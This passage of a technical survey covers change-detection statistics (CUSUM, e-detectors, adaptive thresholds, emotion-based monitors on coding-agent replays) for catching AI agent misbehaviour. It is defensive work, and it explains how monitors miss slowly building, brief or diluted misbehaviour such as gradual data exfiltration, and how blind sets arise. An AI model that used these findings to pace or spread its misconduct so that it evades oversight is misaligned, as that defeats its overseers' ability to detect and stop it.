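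The inequality also rules out the frequent early false alarms that a long ARL alone permits. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* builds detectors that satisfy the same inequality, but only for independent observations. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying the inequality is equivalent to an e-detector crossing a level. The proof constructs that e-detector from the alarm itself, as a process that jumps from 0 to $b$ when the alarm sounds, so the theorem doesn't help to design one.

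A chart that does not satisfy the inequality can detect a change at the start of the stream sooner. Ramdas describes a single-score chart with exactly the required ARL that is more likely than any e-detector to catch a change at the first observation, but its worst-case delay later in the stream is longer.

The guarantee slows detection when scores are well behaved. In the worked example with independent scores, a CUSUM threshold of 8.04 is enough for a 1% false-alarm rate in 200-step runs. Relying on the inequality alone requires a threshold of 20,000, or 9.9 on the CUSUM's logarithmic scale, which adds almost four steps to the mean delay.

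A lifetime guarantee requires more evidence before an alarm, especially for later onsets. The monitor has to divide its total allowance for false alarms among all possible onsets, so a late one gets a small share. With the division that Saha and Ramdas suggest, a 1% lifetime limit requires about 16.2 units of evidence for an onset at step 1,000. An e-detector that limits false alarms to 1% by step 1,000 needs 11.5. At half a unit per step, the first-order delays are about 32 and 23 steps.

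### E-detectors for Markov data

Saha and Ramdas construct an e-detector for sequences of flags and passes in which the chance of a flag depends on the previous action. The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities before or after the onset. The method calculates the evidence against every possible pair of normal probabilities and alarms only when even the best-fitting pair has become implausible.

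The false-alarm guarantee holds at any threshold, not only in the limit. With a threshold of $A$, the ARL is at least $A$, and the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ steps is at most $m/A$. A second version bounds the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime.

The only result for the delay is a limiting one. As $A$ grows, the mean delay is at most ln(A) divided by the evidence per step, the same first-order delay as for a monitor given both sets of probabilities. The clustered flags provide 0.16 of evidence per step, so with $A$ = 10,000 the first-order delay is about 56 steps. The actual delay would be longer because this calculation omits the evidence needed to estimate the probabilities.

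These results assume that normal behaviour is a two-state Markov process with constant transition probabilities, and that both probabilities stay a known distance away from 0 and 1. An agent whose chance of a flag depends on the last ten actions, or on the stage of the task, violates this assumption. The delay result also requires a stretch of normal behaviour before the onset that is much longer than ln(A), because the monitor learns the baseline from it. If the agent misbehaves from its first action, there is no change to detect. In the lifetime version, the process after the onset could itself be normal behaviour for some agent, so the monitor must have a positive chance of never alarming on it, which makes its mean delay infinite.

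The monitor keeps one e-process starting at each past step, and at each new step it searches for the best-fitting pair of probabilities. Total computation therefore grows at least with the square of the number of steps, which is manageable for an agent run of a hundred actions but not for an endless stream. Saha and Ramdas mention that dropping some of the starting points reduces computation without affecting the false-alarm guarantee.

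### Delay in conformal martingales

Conformal martingales require no model of the scores. At each step the monitor ranks the new score among all the scores so far and converts the rank into a conformal p-value between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, whatever the distribution of the scores. The monitor bets against uniformity, and its wealth is an e-process. Vladimir Vovk developed this method and versions of it that resemble the CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule.

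Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that these methods can have very long delays even when their false-alarm guarantees hold. In one of their examples, the delay of the standard lifetime version grows in proportion to the number of steps before the onset, because the wealth shrinks over those steps. In another, the delay of the ARL versions grows with the square root of the ARL. For an ARL of 10,000, the square root is 100, while the natural logarithm is 9.2.

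Bhattacharyya and Ramdas restart the betting at every step and learn from the data how to rank the observations. The delay is at most about ln(ARL)/D for the ARL version and grows with the logarithm of the onset step for the lifetime version. They prove that no method can do better to first order when the onset comes late. They also simulated the lifetime version with a rise of 1.2 standard deviations and 50 streams for each onset. The median delay was up to about 350 times shorter than that of Vovk's method, with the largest gap at the latest onset. The simulation capped delays at five times the length of the normal stretch.

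The delay results require independent observations, and the false-alarm guarantees require at least exchangeable ones. Correlated scores violate both requirements. A cluster of high scores in a normal run produces a cluster of extreme ranks, which the restarted bets treat as evidence of a change. A designer can restore exchangeability by giving each whole run a single score and ranking runs instead of steps, but the monitor then detects a change only after several runs and cannot stop an agent partway through one.

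## Theory: signals and baselines that change

The formulas so far assume that the mean score jumps once and stays at its new level, and that designers know the exact distribution of normal scores. But misbehaviour can build up slowly, stop after a few steps or differ in strength from run to run, and designers have to estimate the baseline from limited data. The calculations below work through each of these cases for the monitor from the worked example, with σ = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 6.91. They use the simple formulas for independent scores, without corrections except where noted.

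### Signals that build up gradually

Suppose the mean score rises by β = 0.05 per step after the onset instead of jumping. For the first k/β = 10 steps the signal is weaker than the allowance, so the mean increment is negative and the reset keeps the total near zero. From then on, the mean increment itself grows by β per step, and after another $s$ steps the total has climbed by about $\beta s^2/2$. It reaches the threshold when $s = \sqrt{2h/\beta}$, so the alarm comes near

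$$T \approx \frac{k}{\beta} + \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\beta}}.$$

This is 10 + 16.6, or about 27 steps, by which time the signal strength is 1.3.

The spread follows from dividing the noise by the slope at the crossing. The reset discards most of the noise from the first 10 steps, so the noise comes mainly from the last 16.6 and has a standard deviation of √16.6, or 4.1. The total is then rising by 0.05 × 16.6 = 0.83 per step, which gives a spread of 4.9 steps. In general the spread is

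$$\frac{\sigma}{(2h)^{1/4}\,\beta^{3/4}}.$$

A steady signal of strength 0.75 has a mean delay of 27.6 steps, almost the same as the ramp's, but a spread of 21.0. The ramp's alarm time varies much less because its total is climbing more than three times as fast when it reaches the threshold. A ramp half as steep takes about 43 steps, with a spread of 8.2.

The formula for the mean delay assumes that the total is zero when the signal reaches the allowance, but random swings and resets have usually raised it somewhat by then. Correcting for this and for overshoot lowers the calculated mean delay from 27 to about 24 steps, and from 43 to about 38 for the slower ramp.

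Since the spread is only about a fifth of the mean, doubling the speed of a ramp can raise the chance of an alarm before a fixed deadline from a few per cent to nearly 100%. In the preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) found a similarly sharp transition in simulated walking robots. A model predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and the prediction error served as the score. From step 300 of each 1,000-step episode, Hong added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings. When Hong made the added error grow faster from one test to the next, the share of episodes with an alarm rose abruptly from about 0% to about 100% for three types of detector.

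Hong attributes the missed ramps to the model's treating slow change as normal variation. The fixed length of the episodes may also explain much of the pattern, because a slow ramp had only 700 steps in which to become visible. A one-legged robot had even less time. When the added error grew by 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50. (This robot also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no added error.)

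### The shortest possible delay for a changing signal

Lorden's bound, ln(ARL) divided by the divergence, assumes that every step after the onset supplies the same average evidence. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, replace the constant divergence with a growth function $g(n)$, the total average evidence from the first $n$ steps after the onset. To first order, the shortest possible worst-case mean delay is the $n$ that solves

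$$g(n) = \ln(\text{ARL}).$$

For a steady signal, $g(n)$ is $nD$, which gives Lorden's bound. For a ramp, the divergence at the $i$-th step is $\beta^2 i^2/2$, so $g(n)$ is about $\beta^2 n^3/6$. With β = 0.05 and an ARL of 1,980, the bound is 26 steps, and the simple formula gives 27 for the fixed CUSUM. With β = 0.01, the bound is 77 steps and the formula gives 87. The fixed CUSUM's delay exceeds the bound by more on the slower ramp because the signal stays below the CUSUM's allowance for the first 50 steps.

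If the mean score grows exponentially, the best delay grows only with the logarithm of ln(ARL), so a stricter limit on false alarms adds very little delay. If the signal fades, a stricter limit adds more delay than it would for a steady signal. For example, a signal that starts at strength 1 and falls as $i^{-0.2}$ has halved by step 32. At an ARL of 1,980, the bound on the delay is about 44 steps for this signal, compared with 15 for a steady one. Squaring the ARL doubles the bound for the steady signal but roughly triples it for the fading one, to about 134 steps.

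The ordinary CUSUM is poor at detecting this fading signal. By step 32, when the signal falls to the allowance, the total has risen by only about 3.5 on average, which is half the threshold. The mean increment is negative from then on, so an alarm depends on a chance run of high scores. The theory of Liang and colleagues covers only signals that fade more slowly than the inverse square root of time, because otherwise the evidence accumulates too slowly or stays below a fixed total.

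Reaching the bound requires a different calculation from the CUSUM's. When a signal changes over time, the evidence in a score depends on the time since onset, so a single running total cannot represent every possible onset. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the mean grows by a factor of *e* at each step. With scores of 1, 0 and 10, the most likely onset is step 2 after the second score, but moves back to step 1 after the third. A CUSUM that had restarted at step 2 would have discarded the evidence from step 1.

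Their window-limited CUSUM instead recalculates the evidence for every possible onset within the last $m$ steps and alarms when the largest value reaches $h$. The ARL is still at least $e^h$. The window should be longer than the expected delay, but in their simulations its length mattered only for some signals. Windows of 12, 25 and 100 steps performed almost identically when the signal grew exponentially, but short windows were clearly slower to detect a fading signal.

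To use this method, the designer must know how the signal changes after the onset. If the designer knows only a family of possible shapes, the monitor can also search over that family, which requires a higher threshold but does not change the delay to first order. The 2023 paper *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* seeks rules that work when the changing distribution is not precisely known.

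### Signals that end

An agent may send private data to an outsider over ten actions and then return to its task. Whether the monitor catches this depends on the chance that the total reaches the threshold before the signal ends, which the inverse Gaussian law supplies. For a signal that lasts $L$ steps, the chance is

$$P(T \le L) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu L - h}{\sigma\sqrt{L}}\right) + e^{2\mu h/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu L + h}{\sigma\sqrt{L}}\right),$$

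where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the chance that the total is above the threshold at the end of the signal. The second is the chance that it crossed earlier and has since fallen back.

At a signal strength of 1, μ is 0.5 and the chance of catching a ten-step signal is 27% + 8%, which comes to about 36% when the terms are not rounded first. The average total after ten steps is 5, which is below the threshold, so the monitor catches the signal only in runs with higher scores than usual. For a five-step signal, the chance is about 4%. Lowering the threshold to 5 raises the ten-step chance to 62% but cuts the ARL from about 1,980 steps to about 285.

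Concentrated misbehaviour is easier to catch than the same amount spread out. A signal of strength 2 over five steps and a signal of strength 1 over ten steps both add ten points to the scores. The chance of an alarm is 66% for the shorter signal and 36% for the longer one, because the allowance subtracts 2.5 points from the shorter signal and 5 from the longer one.

The monitor may still raise an alarm after the signal ends. If the total is at 5 when the signal ends, it has about a 15% chance of reaching the threshold before it returns to zero, under the Brownian approximation. Such an alarm may help an investigator, but it comes too late to stop the misbehaviour.

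Mean delay is therefore a poor measure for short signals. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues for using the probability of an alarm within a fixed interval instead. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) likewise compares monitors by their chance of catching a signal of a given length, subject to a limit on false detections.

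A designer who knows that misbehaviour never lasts more than ten steps can drop scores older than that, because they would only add noise. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) derives the CUSUM, a window-limited CUSUM and a moving average from the same maximum-likelihood principle, and compares their performance on temporary changes.

### Signal strength that differs between runs

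One agent may misbehave blatantly and another subtly, so a monitor's delays come from a mixture of distributions. The law of total variance splits the variance of the delay into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid \mu)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[T \mid \mu]).$$

The variance in delay has two parts, the average variance among runs with the same signal strength and the variance of the mean delays across different strengths.

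Suppose half of the runs have a signal strength of 1 and half have 0.75, so that μ is 0.5 or 0.25. The mean delays are 13.8 and 27.6 steps, which average 20.7. The variances are 55 and 442, which average 249, and the difference between the two means adds 48. The overall standard deviation is therefore √297, or 17.2 steps. Most of the variance comes from variation in alarm timing among the weak-signal runs, and only a sixth comes from the difference between the two means.

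Using the average signal strength, 0.875, for every run would be misleading because it gives a mean delay of 18.4 steps and a spread of 11.4, both well below the mixture's values. The corrections for resets and overshoot reduce the mixture's mean to about 19.3 steps and its spread to 12.6, but the spread is still nearly twice that of the strong-signal runs alone.

A small share of very weak signals can account for most of the spread in delay. If nine runs in ten have a signal strength of 1 and the tenth has 0.4, which is below the allowance, the corrected mean delay rises from 14.2 to about 25 steps and the spread rises from 6.7 to about 47. An operator who has waited 40 steps without an alarm can also infer that the signal is probably weak, since most of the runs that remain are weak ones.

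Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, reports delays with this kind of long right tail. In simulations of many interacting agents, the monitor's median delay was 71 steps, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 39 to 177. The simulations varied the number of agents, how much they could observe and the share that acted maliciously. This variation may have mixed strong and weak signals, which could explain the tail. But a single weak signal also produces a long right tail, so the summary figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

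### Baselines estimated from too little data

An error in the baseline mean changes every increment by the same amount. If the designer sets the mean 0.25 standard deviations too low, normal scores look slightly suspicious and the mean increment during normal behaviour is −0.25 instead of −0.5. The ARL falls from about 1,980 steps to about 220, or from 6,400 to about 410 with Siegmund's correction for overshoot.

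An equal error in the other direction raises the ARL to about 28,000 steps, but at a signal strength of 1 it also doubles the mean delay from 13.8 to 27.6 steps. The next table shows the effect of misestimating the mean by one standard error, for baselines estimated from different numbers of independent normal scores.

| Normal scores used | Standard error | ARL if the baseline is too low | ARL if the baseline is too high |
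|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 220 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 770 | 5,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1,460 | 2,730 |

About a third of baseline samples have an error larger than one standard error. Positive correlation between scores makes the problem worse, because it then takes more scores to reach the same precision.

Errors in the standard deviation also change the ARL. Underestimating it by 10%, a typical error with 50 scores, reduces the ARL to about 650 steps. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a more extreme example from a textbook by Hawkins and Olwell, in which estimating the variance puts the true ARL two orders of magnitude from its intended value.

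Averaging over possible baseline samples hides this risk. The ARLs of 220 and 28,000 average about 14,000, seven times the intended value, even though the monitor with an ARL of 220 raises false alarms about nine times as often as intended. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes the same problem in control charts, where estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases.

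Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, calculated how the ARL of a CUSUM designed for an ARL of 100 varies between baseline samples. The ARL still varied substantially between samples of 1,000 observations. A few very long ARLs had pulled the average over all possible samples above 100, so adjusting the threshold to make that average 100 made very short ARLs slightly more common.

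Gandy and Kvaløy instead raise the threshold enough for most users to get at least the intended ARL. They treat the estimated baseline as the truth, draw many artificial samples from it and estimate a new baseline from each. For each new baseline, they calculate how far the threshold based on it falls below the one needed for the intended ARL. Adding a margin that covers this shortfall in 90% of the artificial samples gives the real monitor about a 90% chance of having at least the intended ARL. In the worked example with 100 baseline scores and a known standard deviation, this raises the threshold from 6.91 to about 8.5. If the estimated baseline is correct, the higher threshold adds about three steps to the mean delay.

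Another remedy is to keep improving the baseline estimate while the monitor runs. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (Lombard and Hawkins, 2019) describes a self-starting CUSUM, which compares each new score with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones, then transforms the result to account for the uncertainty in those estimates. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the transformed scores behave exactly as if the baseline were known, so the usual threshold gives the intended ARL after a warm-up of a few observations.

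This claim is disputed. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer argued in 2015 that users would still get different ARLs because their warm-up observations differ. Lombard and Hawkins reply that this happens only if a user returns to the same warm-up data after every alarm. The method requires fresh warm-up data each time, and a user who follows it gets run lengths that average out to the intended ARL. Their argument does not help an operator who calibrates an AI monitor once and then applies it to thousands of runs. All of those runs share the same baseline error, so the operator's results depend on the ARL for that particular baseline.

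### Baselines that update themselves

A baseline that keeps updating after the onset of misbehaviour also includes scores from the misbehaviour. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, note that quality engineers usually take the baseline mean from a target or a preliminary sample. In machine learning, most versions of the CUSUM for detecting changes in data instead use the average of all observations so far, including the current one. Franck and colleagues consider it more reasonable to leave out the current observation, as self-starting charts do. A score then doesn't affect the baseline it is compared with, but it still affects the baseline for later scores.

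Suppose the mean score jumps by 1 after $n_0$ normal steps. After $t$ more steps, the running average has risen by $t/(n_0+t)$, which leaves a signal of only $n_0/(n_0+t)$. This falls below the allowance of 0.5 once the abnormal stretch is longer than the normal one. Ignoring noise, the total peaks at that point at about $0.19n_0$, so it never reaches the alarm threshold of 6.91 if the misbehaviour starts before about step 36. If it starts after 100 normal steps, the alarm comes about 16 steps later, compared with 14 for a fixed baseline.

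An exponentially weighted baseline gives old scores less and less weight, so it absorbs a change no matter how long the normal stretch was. If the baseline moves 2% of the way towards each new score, then after a jump of 1 the total peaks at only about 7.7, roughly 35 steps after the onset. The mean path crosses the threshold after about 23 steps, but it is then rising by only 0.13 per step, so the actual alarm time varies widely.

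Slow ramps are even harder to detect with such a baseline. If the mean score rises by 0.002 per step, the baseline follows it and settles 0.1 behind. The monitor then raises an alarm about every 770 steps instead of every 1,980, as if its baseline were permanently 0.1 too low, however far behaviour has moved. With a fixed baseline, the signal keeps growing, and the first alarm comes at about 330 steps according to the simple formula.

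### The Price of Self-Calibration

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out how much evidence an adaptive monitor can produce before it absorbs a change. The single-author preprint studies an adjustable threshold on individual scores rather than a CUSUM. Write $q_t$ for the threshold, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the score at step $t$ exceeds it and 0 otherwise. The monitor updates the threshold by

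$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where α is the intended share of steps with an alarm and η, the gain, sets the speed of adaptation. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.005. Adaptive conformal inference, a popular method for keeping error rates on target when data change, uses the same kind of update.

For any sequence of scores, summing the updates over any period shows that the number of alarms beyond the intended share equals the change in the threshold divided by η. As long as the threshold stays within fixed limits, the long-run alarm rate must therefore equal α whether or not anything is wrong, so a rate that stays on target shows only that the threshold has adapted.

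**Evidence from a jump.** When the mean score rises permanently by δ, the threshold eventually settles δ higher than it otherwise would. The jump therefore causes about δ/η extra alarms in total, however long the misbehaviour lasts. With a gain of η = 0.05, a rise of one standard deviation causes about 20 extra alarms, after which the alarm rate returns to 10%.

Atarmla proves that this evidence budget is accurate to within one alarm by comparing two monitors that receive the same noise, only one of which has the jump. Subtracting δ from the scores and threshold of the monitor with the jump makes it identical to the other, except that its threshold starts δ lower. Whenever a score lands between the two thresholds, only the monitor with the lower threshold raises an alarm, and the gap shrinks by η. Once the gap is smaller than η, it stays that small. If δ is a whole multiple of η, the gap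 closes and the budget is exact. In simulations of six jump sizes that were multiples of η, all 50 runs at each size matched the budget exactly.

**Evidence from a ramp.** When the mean score rises by $c$ per step, the threshold must rise equally fast to keep up, so the long-run alarm rate is α + $c$/η. A rise of 0.001 per step increases the rate from 10% to 12%, and the rate stays there however far the mean moves. If $c$ reaches η(1 − α), or 0.045 in this example, the threshold cannot keep up even if it rises at every step, and the alarm rate tends to 100%.

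The alarm rate can be misleading. In a simulation, a jump of four standard deviations briefly raised the alarm rate over a moving window to 26%, but a ramp that reached eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

**Detecting the extra alarms.** A second detector can detect a small, lasting rise in the alarm rate, but it needs an accurate estimate of the rate's normal variation. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next alarm less likely, so alarms are negatively correlated and their long-run variance is zero. The standard deviation of the alarm rate over $L$ steps therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/$L$, not 1/√$L$ as for independent alarms. Over 800 steps, the standard deviation is 0.0040, while the formula for independent alarms gives 0.0106.

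Atarmla compared second detectors based on these two figures. Neither detector raised a false flag in 40 normal runs. When a ramp raised the alarm rate by 1.6 percentage points, the correctly calibrated detector detected it in every run and the other in 12% of runs. Some slow changes that an adaptive monitor seems to absorb can therefore still be detected from its alarms.

No monitor can reliably detect some slow faults, because they look the same as harmless change. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless changes in the score of up to 0.001 per step in either direction, and raise false alarms in at most 5% of such cases. If misbehaviour raises the score by 0.002 per step while a harmless change lowers it by 0.001, the score rises by 0.001 per step overall, which the monitor has to tolerate. Its chance of raising an alarm is then at most 5%, whatever rule it uses and however long it runs.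 The same argument applies to e-processes and other methods with strict false-alarm guarantees.

In general, tolerating changes up to a speed $v$ creates a blind set containing every fault with a speed of up to 2$v$. A fault with a speed between $v$ and 2$v$ escapes detection only if a harmless change offsets part of it. If nothing else is changing, the observed speed exceeds the tolerated limit and a monitor may detect the fault. Atarmla calls all faults in the blind set invisible, which is true only in the worst case, but acknowledges that detection may be possible when offsetting changes are unlikely.

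Atarmla also argues that an adaptive monitor can create its own blind set. If an operator accepts any alarm rate within two percentage points of the target, a monitor with a gain of 0.05 treats every change of up to 0.001 per step as normal. If later checks are then required to tolerate whatever the monitor absorbed, they can miss faults of up to twice that speed in the worst case. A smaller gain narrows the blind set and produces more extra alarms after a jump, but the monitor also takes longer to settle after a legitimate change. Keeping a fixed reference sample avoids absorption, but Atarmla notes that this does not work when some changes are legitimate.

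**Assumptions.** The link between extra alarms and the movement of the threshold holds for any scores. The proofs for jumps and ramps require independent noise from a fixed distribution and misbehaviour that only adds to the score. Scores from an AI agent often violate the first condition, and misbehaviour may change their variability as well as their mean. The results are exact only for this update rule and approximate for thresholds based on a sliding window. All the experiments apply the rule to simulated bell-shaped noise, so they confirm the algebra but do not test the monitor on a real system.

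Atarmla presents Hong's robots as an example of the same absorption. But Hong's detectors compared prediction errors with a baseline recorded before the change, and neither that baseline nor the prediction model adapted during an episode. The update rule therefore cannot explain why the detectors missed slow ramps.

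## Simulated and replayed streams

In a simulation, the experimenter decides when behaviour changes and by how much, so the delay of each alarm can be measured exactly. In a replay, the experimenter reruns the monitor on a recording with one thing altered, such as the time between actions. Both designs can isolate a single cause, which is hard with live agents. But the streams may not resemble real use. Simulated noise is usually independent and bell-shaped, and a recorded agent cannot react to the altered conditions.

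### Accumulation on a simulated ramp

In a small test in an appendix to *GeomHerd*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) checked the basic claim that adding up scores speeds up the detection of mild changes. Their scores were bell-shaped noise whose mean started to rise steadily at a chosen step. They set both a CUSUM and a single-score rule to a false-alarm rate of about 10% on unchanged streams. Both rules raised an alarm in every changed stream, with a median delay of 28 steps for the CUSUM and 49 for the single-score rule.

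The theoretical gap is similar. On a ramp of 0.05 per step, the CUSUM from the worked example takes about 24 steps to raise an alarm. A single-score rule with the same ARL of 6,400 needs a threshold of 3.6 standard deviations and has a median delay of about 43 steps on that ramp.

Yang and colleagues call their test a sanity check. Their main subject is herding among simulated traders, which they try to predict from a score of how closely the traders copy one another. The advantage of accumulation on clean noise did not carry over to this score. A plain CUSUM caught essentially none of the herding events in advance, while a single-score rule caught 13%. The CUSUM version they chose as their main detector caught 4%, and it also raised alarms in 7% of the runs without herding.

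### Steps and seconds

A CUSUM counts steps, but some monitors let evidence fade with clock time, for example by half every few minutes. The two approaches are equivalent for a sensor that reports at a fixed rate, but an agent's actions may come seconds apart when its tools are fast, or minutes apart when a person has to approve each one. The single-author preprint *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) tested how much this matters.

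Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each run had 25 to 59 actions. The monitor uses eight rules to convert each action into changes in the modelled emotions of a human developer in the agent's place. Modelled frustration lies between 0 and 1 and decays towards a baseline of 0.10 with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor alarms at every action where frustration is at least 0.7. Modgil varied only the interval between actions, trying nine values from 0 to 600 seconds.

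In the table, a constant alarm means frustration stayed at or above 0.7 for at least 90% of the actions after it first reached that level. The second column gives the half-life in actions.

| Seconds between actions | Half-life in actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Runs with a constant alarm | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no decay | 20 of 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 150 | 20 of 20 | 20 | 18 |
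| 5 | 30 | 19 of 20 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 | 10 | 14 of 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 1 or less | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

At one second per action, the half-life is longer than any of the runs, so the monitor adds up the evidence with almost no fading. At 60 seconds per action, much of the evidence fades before more arrives. The same behaviour therefore keeps the alarm on constantly in a fast system but rarely triggers it in a slow one.

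### The balance formula

A short calculation predicts roughly where the change from constant alarm to silence occurs. At the threshold θ = 0.7, frustration is 0.6 above its baseline B = 0.10. If Δt seconds pass before the next action, it loses a share $1-2^{-\Delta t/T_{1/2}}$ of that excess, where $T_{1/2}$ is the half-life. Frustration can stay at the threshold only if the average input per action, r, makes up for the loss:

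$$r \ge \left(1-2^{-\Delta t/T_{1/2}}\right)(\theta-B).$$

The longest interval that satisfies this is

$$\Delta t^* = -\frac{T_{1/2}}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(1-\frac{r}{\theta-B}\right).$$

In Modgil's runs, the average input r was between 0.015 and 0.036 per action. With r = 0.015, the ratio r/(θ − B) is 0.025, and the formula gives 216.4 × 0.0253, or about 5.5 seconds. With r = 0.036, the ratio is 0.06, and the formula gives about 13.4 seconds. At an interval of 60 seconds, frustration at the threshold would fall by 0.145 per action, about four times the largest average input.

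These values have the right order of magnitude, but only 8 of the 20 predictions fell within the observed range for their run. Nine runs changed over between 15 and 30 seconds, later than the formula predicted for any run. One reason is that frustration cannot exceed 1. Further input had no effect after it reached that limit, so Modgil's estimates of r were too low for some runs. Estimating r only from the actions before saturation made many predictions too high, and only six were correct. An average also ignores bursts, in which several errors in quick succession can push frustration over the threshold even if their average rate is too low to keep it there.

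The change from alarm to silence does not depend on the emotional model. Modgil also built a single-variable leaky accumulator with the same half-life and threshold, which adds 0.15 for each action that ends in an error. It produced a constant alarm in all 20 runs at an interval of zero and never reached the threshold at 60 seconds or more. The balance formula works somewhat better here. Between 9% and 64% of the actions in a run ended in errors, so the formula predicts a changeover between about 4 and 32 seconds. The actual changeover came between 1 and 30 seconds in 16 runs, between 30 and 60 seconds in three runs with many errors, and between 0 and 1 second in the run with the fewest errors.

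### A CUSUM on the same errors

Modgil then ran a CUSUM on the same errors, with an allowance of 0.10 per action and a threshold of 1. Its alarms were identical at all nine intervals because the calculation does not use time. An exponentially weighted average that fades by a fixed share per action would also be unaffected by the interval.

The CUSUM was consistent but not selective. Two errors separated by up to eight clean actions were enough to cross its threshold. Modgil reports 26 alarms per run, in runs that averaged only about 36 actions. The total kept climbing because error rates were mostly above the allowance. Avoiding this would require setting the allowance and threshold from normal runs.

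Counting steps also means that the delay in seconds depends on how fast the agent acts. A delay of 14 actions lasts about 21 seconds if the agent acts every 1.5 seconds, but 14 minutes if it acts once a minute.

To stop the emotion monitor's repeated alarms, Modgil recommends an alarm only when frustration rises through 0.7, with no further alarm until it has fallen below 0.5. This rule produced zero to three alarms per run in all the tests. At long intervals, however, the median run still had no alarm. The first alarm also comes at the same time as under the original rule, because the same first crossing triggers both.

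### Measured intervals and corrections

The benchmark recordings contain no clock times, so Modgil timed five separate debugging runs by a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. The median of the 65 intervals was 1.53 seconds, 90% were at most 2.33 seconds, and the longest, during a slow set of software tests, was 15.87 seconds. Most of these intervals are in the range where the monitor alarms constantly. Modgil also replayed the 20 recorded runs with the five measured sequences of intervals. In 19 of those runs, frustration crossed the threshold once and stayed above it.

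The corrected version of the preprint limits this finding to the system that Modgil timed. The first version claimed that real coding agents in general fall in the constant-alarm range. In a later comparison, a production system with larger models acted more slowly, and frustration never reached its maximum in that system's shorter sessions. The corrected version also fixes the description of how Modgil logged the times. It no longer interprets the correlation of 0.53 between the two leaky monitors' changeover points as meaningful, because the correlation disappears after adjusting for each run's error rate.

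The experiment in Modgil's *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) grew out of an earlier error. In a previous replay of five runs, the emotion-based triggers fired on 39% to 83% of actions, which Modgil attributed to agents building up frustration faster than it faded. An audit then found that the software had always passed the monitor an interval of zero, so nothing had faded. A second correction followed because none of the eight rules could reduce frustration. None of the 765 signals from the 20 runs reduced it, although the agents' text contained language that suggested recovery at 43 of 714 steps. The saturation therefore came from the monitor's design and is not evidence that the agents failed to recover.

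These replays also lack an agreed onset, so they cannot be used to measure delay. When three trained annotators marked where someone should have intervened in a 56-action run, one chose 8 actions, another 6 and the third 15. No action was on all three lists, and their overall agreement was barely better than chance.

### A classifier that recovers before the alarm

Evidence can also stop accumulating because the monitored system recovers. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) simulates a classifier that keeps learning from its mistakes while a separate CUSUM adds up its errors. If the classifier adapts quickly, its error rate returns to normal before the total reaches the threshold. Here the classifier adapts to the change while the monitor stays fixed, unlike in Atarmla's adaptive monitor, where the threshold adapted.

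The classifier is an adaptive random forest, a group of ten decision trees that vote on each answer. Every tree updates as new examples arrive, and an internal detector replaces trees that have become inaccurate. At a chosen step, Minato and colleagues changed the rule for the correct answer, which immediately raised the error rate by 0.02 to 0.50. They simulated 100 streams for each size of jump. The CUSUM scores an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, then subtracts the normal error rate plus 0.01 from each score.

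With a threshold of 50, the CUSUM caught fewer than 1% of changes of any size. With a threshold of 25, it caught none of the jumps below 0.11 and 92% of those near 0.33, but only 4% of jumps of 0.50. A threshold of 8 worked reliably for jumps above 0.15, but raised far too many false alarms when the classifier also made errors before the change.

Many of the successful alarms came late. In a test with a jump of 0.25 and a threshold of 25, the CUSUM raised an alarm in more than 95% of runs, but in 88% of runs the classifier had already replaced its first tree. Minato and colleagues call an alarm after that replacement a late alarm. The error rate may still be high at that point, because the first replacement only marks the start of structural adaptation. The test followed runs for up to 50,000 steps, long enough for some alarms to occur by chance after the recovery.

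### The bound on a short burst of errors

Minato and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of an alarm during a burst of errors. Suppose the error rate is raised for $W$ steps, each step adds μ to the total on average, and the total is $s_0$ at the onset. For a threshold $h$ above $s_0 + \mu W$,

$$P(\text{alarm during the burst}) \;\le\; W\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,(h-s_0-\mu W)^2}{W}\right).$$

The quantity $h - s_0 - \mu W$ is how far the total must exceed its average path to reach the threshold. The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of bounded random terms is far from its mean. The factor $W$ accounts for all the steps at which the CUSUM might have restarted.

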